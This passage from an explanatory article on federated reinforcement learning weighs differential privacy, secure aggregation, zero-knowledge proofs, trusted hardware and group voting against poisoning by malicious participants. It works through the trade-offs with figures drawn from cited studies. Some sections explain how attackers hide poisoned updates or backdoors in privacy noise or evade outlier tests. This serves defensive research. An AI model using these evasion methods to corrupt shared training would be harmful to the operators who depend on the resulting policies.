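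| Cart Pole | 493 | 496 (*z* = 1) | 376 (*z* = 3) |
| Acrobot | −82 | −83 (*z* = 1) | −90 (*z* = 3) |
| Half Cheetah | 2,106 | 1,549 (*z* = 0.05) | 1,328 (*z* = 0.1) |
| Hopper | 2,208 | 645 (*z* = 0.05) | 809 (*z* = 0.1) |
| Insulin dosing, fixed meals | 79 | 110 (*z* = 0.1) | 17 (*z* = 0.5) |
| Insulin dosing, varying meals | 100 | 21 (*z* = 0.1) | −25 (*z* = 0.5) |

On Cart Pole, privacy with *z* = 1 did not measurably reduce performance. Given the size of the network, the noise in each update was more than twice the signal's maximum length, so the agent learned from updates that were mostly noise. On Hopper, one of the two robot tasks, agents lost 63 to 71 per cent of their reward, although Rio and colleagues write that their method retains most of the performance of ordinary PPO on both. The dosing results vary so much between runs that small differences there mean little.

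The noise on the harder tasks was also too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee. For the dosing tasks, Rio and colleagues put ε at about 38 with *z* = 0.1 and about 8 with *z* = 0.5. These values match the textbook formula with δ = 0.001, which they say is invalid for ε above 1. Under the formula they recommend, ε is at least 1/(2*z*²), so at least 50 for *z* = 0.1 and 200 for *z* = 0.05. An ε of 50 would allow one user's data to make a result e⁵⁰ times more likely. The noise may still hinder practical attacks.

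Local privacy requires far more noise. In *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Ono and Takahashi (2020) had agents learn Cart Pole under three slightly different strengths of gravity, using a network of only 112 parameters. Each agent submitted a single gradient. In the simpler of their two methods, the agent adds Laplace noise to the gradient, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. At ε = 1, the total absolute value of the noise is about 224 times the maximum possible total absolute value of the gradient's components.

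Their other method compresses the gradient before randomising it. At ε = 1, an agent computes one randomly weighted sum of the gradient's components, clips it, and sends either plus or minus *C*. Even if the sum is as large as clipping allows, the agent sends the right sign only 73 per cent of the time.

| Privacy | Median number of submissions before success | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
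| ε = 1 | 25,227 | 85% |
| ε = 2 | 7,549 | 95% |
| ε = 5 | 2,657 | 90% |
| ε = 10 | 11,218 | 90% |
| No privacy | 1,709 | 100% |

Each agent submitted once, so these numbers also equal the number of participants. Strong local privacy required about 15 times as many participants, on one of the easiest tasks in reinforcement learning. The poor result at ε = 10 shows that the compression itself can worsen results. The figures are rough because each setting had 20 runs.

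An earlier design by Zhuo and colleagues adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the Q-values that two agents exchange. They call this differential privacy but give no value of ε, and we can't calculate one because the Q-values are not clipped and so have no limit. An agent that received 100 independently noisy copies of the same value could also average them to reduce the noise's standard deviation to 0.1. The paper is inconsistent about which of two tested versions used noise during testing, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the noise reduced performance.

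### Adding numbers that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation provides a different kind of privacy without reducing accuracy. Suppose participants A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and −2, and want the server to learn only the sum. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each participant then keeps only the remainder after division by 100, so −88 becomes 12.

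| | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20 | +35 | | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20 | | +51 | 38 |
| C | −2 | | −35 | −51 | 12 |

The three numbers sent add up to 109, which is 9 modulo 100, the correct sum. Each message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the update was, so the server cannot infer anything about the update from that message alone. Real protocols use a far larger range and mask every parameter.

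If C disconnects after agreeing on the masks, the server gets 59 + 38 = 97 instead of 11, because the masks that A and B shared with C no longer cancel. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining participants work together to recover the missing masks.

The sum can still reveal a lot. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract 4 and 7 from 9 to learn C's. Sums from successive rounds can also expose a member, like the running totals described earlier. Secure aggregation only hides individual updates from the server, while DP limits what the sum reveals.

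Noise and masking work well together. Each of *N* participants can add noise with standard deviation *zC*/√*N* to its own update before masking it. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of *zC*, so the 30-member federation gets the same 3.3*C* that a trusted server would add, without having to trust the server. If nine members are malicious and leave out their share, the noise falls to about 84 per cent of what the others expected. The honest members can compensate by adding more noise from the start.

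### Why most filters stop working

Secure aggregation also hides poisoned updates. If C in the example sends 30 instead of −2, the sum becomes 41, and the server cannot tell who changed it. The server also cannot clip individual updates, so a malicious member has as much influence as under plain averaging. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FedPG-BR all need to compare individual updates, and testing each participant's policy in a simulator also requires access to them.

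Cryptographic methods can compute a robust aggregation rule on encrypted updates, but this is much slower than summing them because medians and distances require many comparisons or multiplications. With 30 participants, Krum needs the distances between 435 pairs of updates. Krum also outputs one participant's complete update, so the result exposes that update even if the computation is perfectly secret.

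Making that result differentially private would also take far more noise than for an average. Suppose 15 participants send −1 for some parameter and 14 send 1. The median is −1, but if one participant switches from −1 to 1, it becomes 1, a change of 2. The average changes by only 2/29, or about 0.07. Medians are stable when honest participants broadly agree, but standard differential privacy noise must cover the worst case, so a private median needs 29 times as much noise here as a private average.

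| Who adds the noise | Who sees a clean update | Noise in the average of 30 | What the server can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | The server | 3.3*C* | Clean individual updates, but private filtering may need more noise |
| Each participant | Nobody else | 18*C* | Noisy individual updates |
| Participants jointly, with secure aggregation | Nobody else | 3.3*C* | Only the sum |

### How privacy can limit an attacker

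Clipping alone protects against some attacks. In AdAMInG, for example, the attacker sends a policy with the signs of nearly all its parameters reversed. This is a huge change from the previous policy, but if a trusted server clips it to length *C*, the attacker can cancel only about one honest member's largest permitted step.

With noise as well, participant-level DP gives a guarantee about rewards. Let *R* be the final policy's reward, between 0 and *R*_max. For training that includes one malicious participant,

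$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{attacked}}]\;\ge\;e^{-\varepsilon}\big(\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{without it}}]-\delta R_{\max}\big)$$

This follows from the definition of DP, because the attacker's data are among the data whose influence ε limits. The limit also covers the feedback loop in which a poisoned policy corrupts the experience that honest agents collect, provided the attacker cannot manipulate those agents' environments. The attacker then influences them only through the noisy policies that the server releases.

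The guarantee is strong only for very small ε. On Cart Pole, if the policy would average 500 without the attacker and δ is negligible, one attacker cannot reduce the average below 452 when ε is 0.1, 184 when ε is 1, or 3 when ε is 5. With *f* attackers, ε is multiplied by *f*, so three attackers and an ε of 1 lower the guaranteed reward to 25. Even for a single round, an ε of 0.1 would need a *z* of about 48, and the noise in the 30-member example would have a length of about 160*C*.

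The same limit applies to useful information. Suppose only one site has seen a new attack, and without that site the shared policy would have a 5 per cent chance of learning to block it. If participant-level ε is 1, the site's experience can raise this chance to at most about 14 per cent. Strong privacy for participants therefore prevents one site from giving the others early warning, just as the median does. In the earlier example, nine sites sent (1, 0) and a tenth, which had seen the new attack, sent (1, 5). With clipping at length 1, the average is about (0.92, 0.10), so it keeps a little of what the tenth site learned. But with *z* = 1, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.10, about as large as the tenth site's contribution to the second parameter.

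Protecting individual episodes instead makes early warning easier. A site that has recorded 50 episodes of a new attack can teach the others to recognise it without revealing whether any particular episode took place. But a malicious site can also send 50 false episodes, and the guarantee is then too weak to give useful protection against attackers.

Some robust aggregation rules add noise to defend against poisoning rather than to protect privacy. Fang and colleagues tested one called FLAME, which groups updates by direction, discards suspicious ones and adds noise to the rest. On Cart Pole, FLAME was still vulnerable to poisoning when used to train a single shared policy.

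### How noise can shelter an attacker

Noise that participants add themselves offers no such guarantee, because an attacker can skip both the clipping and the noise. In Ono and Takahashi's compressed method with ε = 1, randomisation shrinks an honest agent's message to 46 per cent of its intended value on average, so an attacker that always sends the harmful value has at least 2.2 times the influence of an honest agent. Stronger privacy increases this advantage, and at ε = 0.1 the attacker has 20 times the influence.

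The noise also weakens outlier tests. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ask whether the two protections are compatible in stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training supervised models. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) covers the same topic. Neither title mentions reinforcement learning, but the difficulty within a single round is geometric and does not depend on where the gradients come from.

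With 10,000 parameters and *z* = 1, two identical honest updates end up about 141*C* apart once the participants add noise. The definition of resilience that Ganesh and colleagues use allows an error proportional to the largest distance between honest updates. For the geometric median with three attackers among ten participants, the permitted error is about 300*C*, while the signal is at most *C*. The permitted error grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

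This is an upper limit, but real errors can also be large. Suppose nine of 30 participants are malicious and send an extreme value on the harmful side for each parameter. The median then moves to about the sixth or seventh of the 21 honest values, counted from that side. The noise alone puts that value about 0.55*C* from the middle. Over 10,000 parameters, the shift has a length of about 55*C*. Without noise, the median would have stayed close to the truth if the honest values were similar.

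Attackers can do harm without sending anything extreme. Suppose each of the nine sends an update of length 100*C* that is mostly random but contains a common harmful part of length 10*C*. Any two malicious updates are only slightly more alike than two honest ones. The cosine between them, which measures similarity of direction from −1 to 1, is about 0.01 on average, and honest updates can differ from zero by that much by chance. The random parts largely cancel in the average, but the common parts contribute 3*C*, three times the largest possible signal. Comparing updates in pairs would therefore reveal little, though a server could look for larger patterns among many updates or rounds.

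More training does not necessarily solve the problem. In the method of Ganesh and colleagues, honest agents' running averages get closer over time, and the attackers' influence fades. Averaging over *T* rounds also divides the length of the privacy noise by √*T*. But to keep the same total privacy over *T* rounds, each participant has to multiply its noise by √*T*. The two effects cancel, so the honest averages stay as far apart as after one round with the original noise. This argument ignores changes in the policy between rounds, which a full theory for FRL would have to include.

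There is some experimental evidence that attackers can exploit the noise. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, attacked a federation that trains a supervised model on household electricity use, in which every participant adds Gaussian noise for local privacy. The malicious participants add harmful noise of their own and adjust its strength to the shared model's error on their validation data:

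1. If the error is far below its past average, the model is learning well despite the attack, and they add more.
2. If the error is close to its past average, they add slightly less in order to stay inconspicuous.
3. If the error is far above its past average, they stop for that round.

The researchers compared the adaptive attack with one in which participants sent random parameters. Three detectors were up to 6.8, 12.6 and 13.8 percentage points less accurate against the adaptive attack, and the model's error was also higher in most of the reported comparisons. Random parameters are a weak baseline, however. The study supports the claim that an attacker can hide in privacy noise, but it does not measure how often this would work against a policy.

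Hossain and colleagues also propose a defence in which a Q-learning agent chooses ε. Its reward is higher when the model predicts well, the attack is weak and privacy is strong. The agent needs measurements of the attack's effect from earlier experiments, so it is best prepared for attacks that the defenders already know. It also has to balance privacy against security, because adding noise protects the participants' data but makes an attack easier to hide.

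The conflict is likely to be worse when sites hold different data. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn in their survey that such differences undermine both differential privacy and robust aggregation.

### Proving that an update is small

A federation that uses secure aggregation can restore clipping by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which proves to the server that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. Each participant proves that its masked update has a length of at most *C*, and the server excludes anyone whose proof fails. The survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues covers federated learning with such proofs.

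The proof prevents one member from replacing the whole policy but does not show that the update is honest. If nine of 30 members send updates of length *C* in the direction opposite to the average honest update, they reverse the combined update whenever that average is shorter than 0.43*C*. Three attackers can do so when it is shorter than 0.11*C*. Policy gradients are noisy and honest updates point in different directions, so their average may well be that short, especially near the end of training.

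Data poisoning also passes the test, because a participant that trains on false rewards can clip its gradient and truthfully prove that it is short enough. A backdoor built up over many rounds can pass too, since each step is small. Proofs also take computing time that grows with the number of parameters, which matters more for a radio sensor than for an operator's data centre. If participants add privacy noise before masking, the proof must also allow for the noise or show separately that they generated it correctly.

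### Letting protected hardware see the updates

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the owner of the machine cannot read. Participants would check a signed statement of which program is running, then encrypt their updates so that only that program can read them. The program could clip the updates, then apply any robust aggregation rule or run each policy in a simulator. It could then add noise once and release only the result.

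Running the aggregation program inside secure hardware would let it test individual updates without showing them to the server's owner. For a small group of rival operators, this is probably the most flexible compromise, because a program that uses a clipped average needs no more noise than a trusted server would. But participants must trust the manufacturer and the people who wrote the program, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing or memory use. A filter inside the hardware would also still mistake useful rare experience for an attack, and a private median would still need more noise than a private average.

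### Secret sums within voting groups

Fang and colleagues propose a defence in which separately trained groups vote on each action. This suggests a compromise that doesn't require inspecting individual updates. Secure aggregation can run inside each group, so the server sees only one sum per group.

The voting certificate survives this change, even if each group uses plain averaging. Its proof already assumes that a single malicious member controls its group's entire policy, so it does not matter whether the group has a filter. The only requirements are that the groups train separately and that the server combines the votes honestly. But without robust rules inside the groups, there is little protection beyond the certificate, which covers very few attackers. For the federation sizes and numbers of groups that Fang and colleagues tested, a unanimous vote guarantees the following:

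| Agents | Groups | Malicious agents covered | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 7 | 3 | 6.0% |
| 70 | 7 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 90 | 9 | 4 | 4.4% |

When 30 per cent of agents were malicious, the vote worked well in the experiments only if the groups used robust rules internally, and secure aggregation makes those rules impossible to apply.

Adding differential privacy weakens the vote further. With 30 agents in five groups, each average covers only six updates, so noise added once per group has a length of about 17*C*, instead of 3.3*C* for a single average over all 30. Noisier policies disagree more often, and each lost vote reduces the number of attackers the certificate covers. Small groups also hide their members less well. Two colluding members of a group of six can work out the sum of the other four updates, and secure aggregation hides nothing in a group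 of one.

The vote withstands a certain number of corrupted groups, however many attackers are in each. The certificate is given as a number of malicious agents only because each agent could be in a different group. If five operators with six base stations each formed one group per operator, a unanimous vote would withstand two completely malicious operators, or 12 of the 30 stations. Secure aggregation would then hide the individual stations' updates, but every operator would receive the others' complete policies, and each policy would have been trained on only one operator's traffic.
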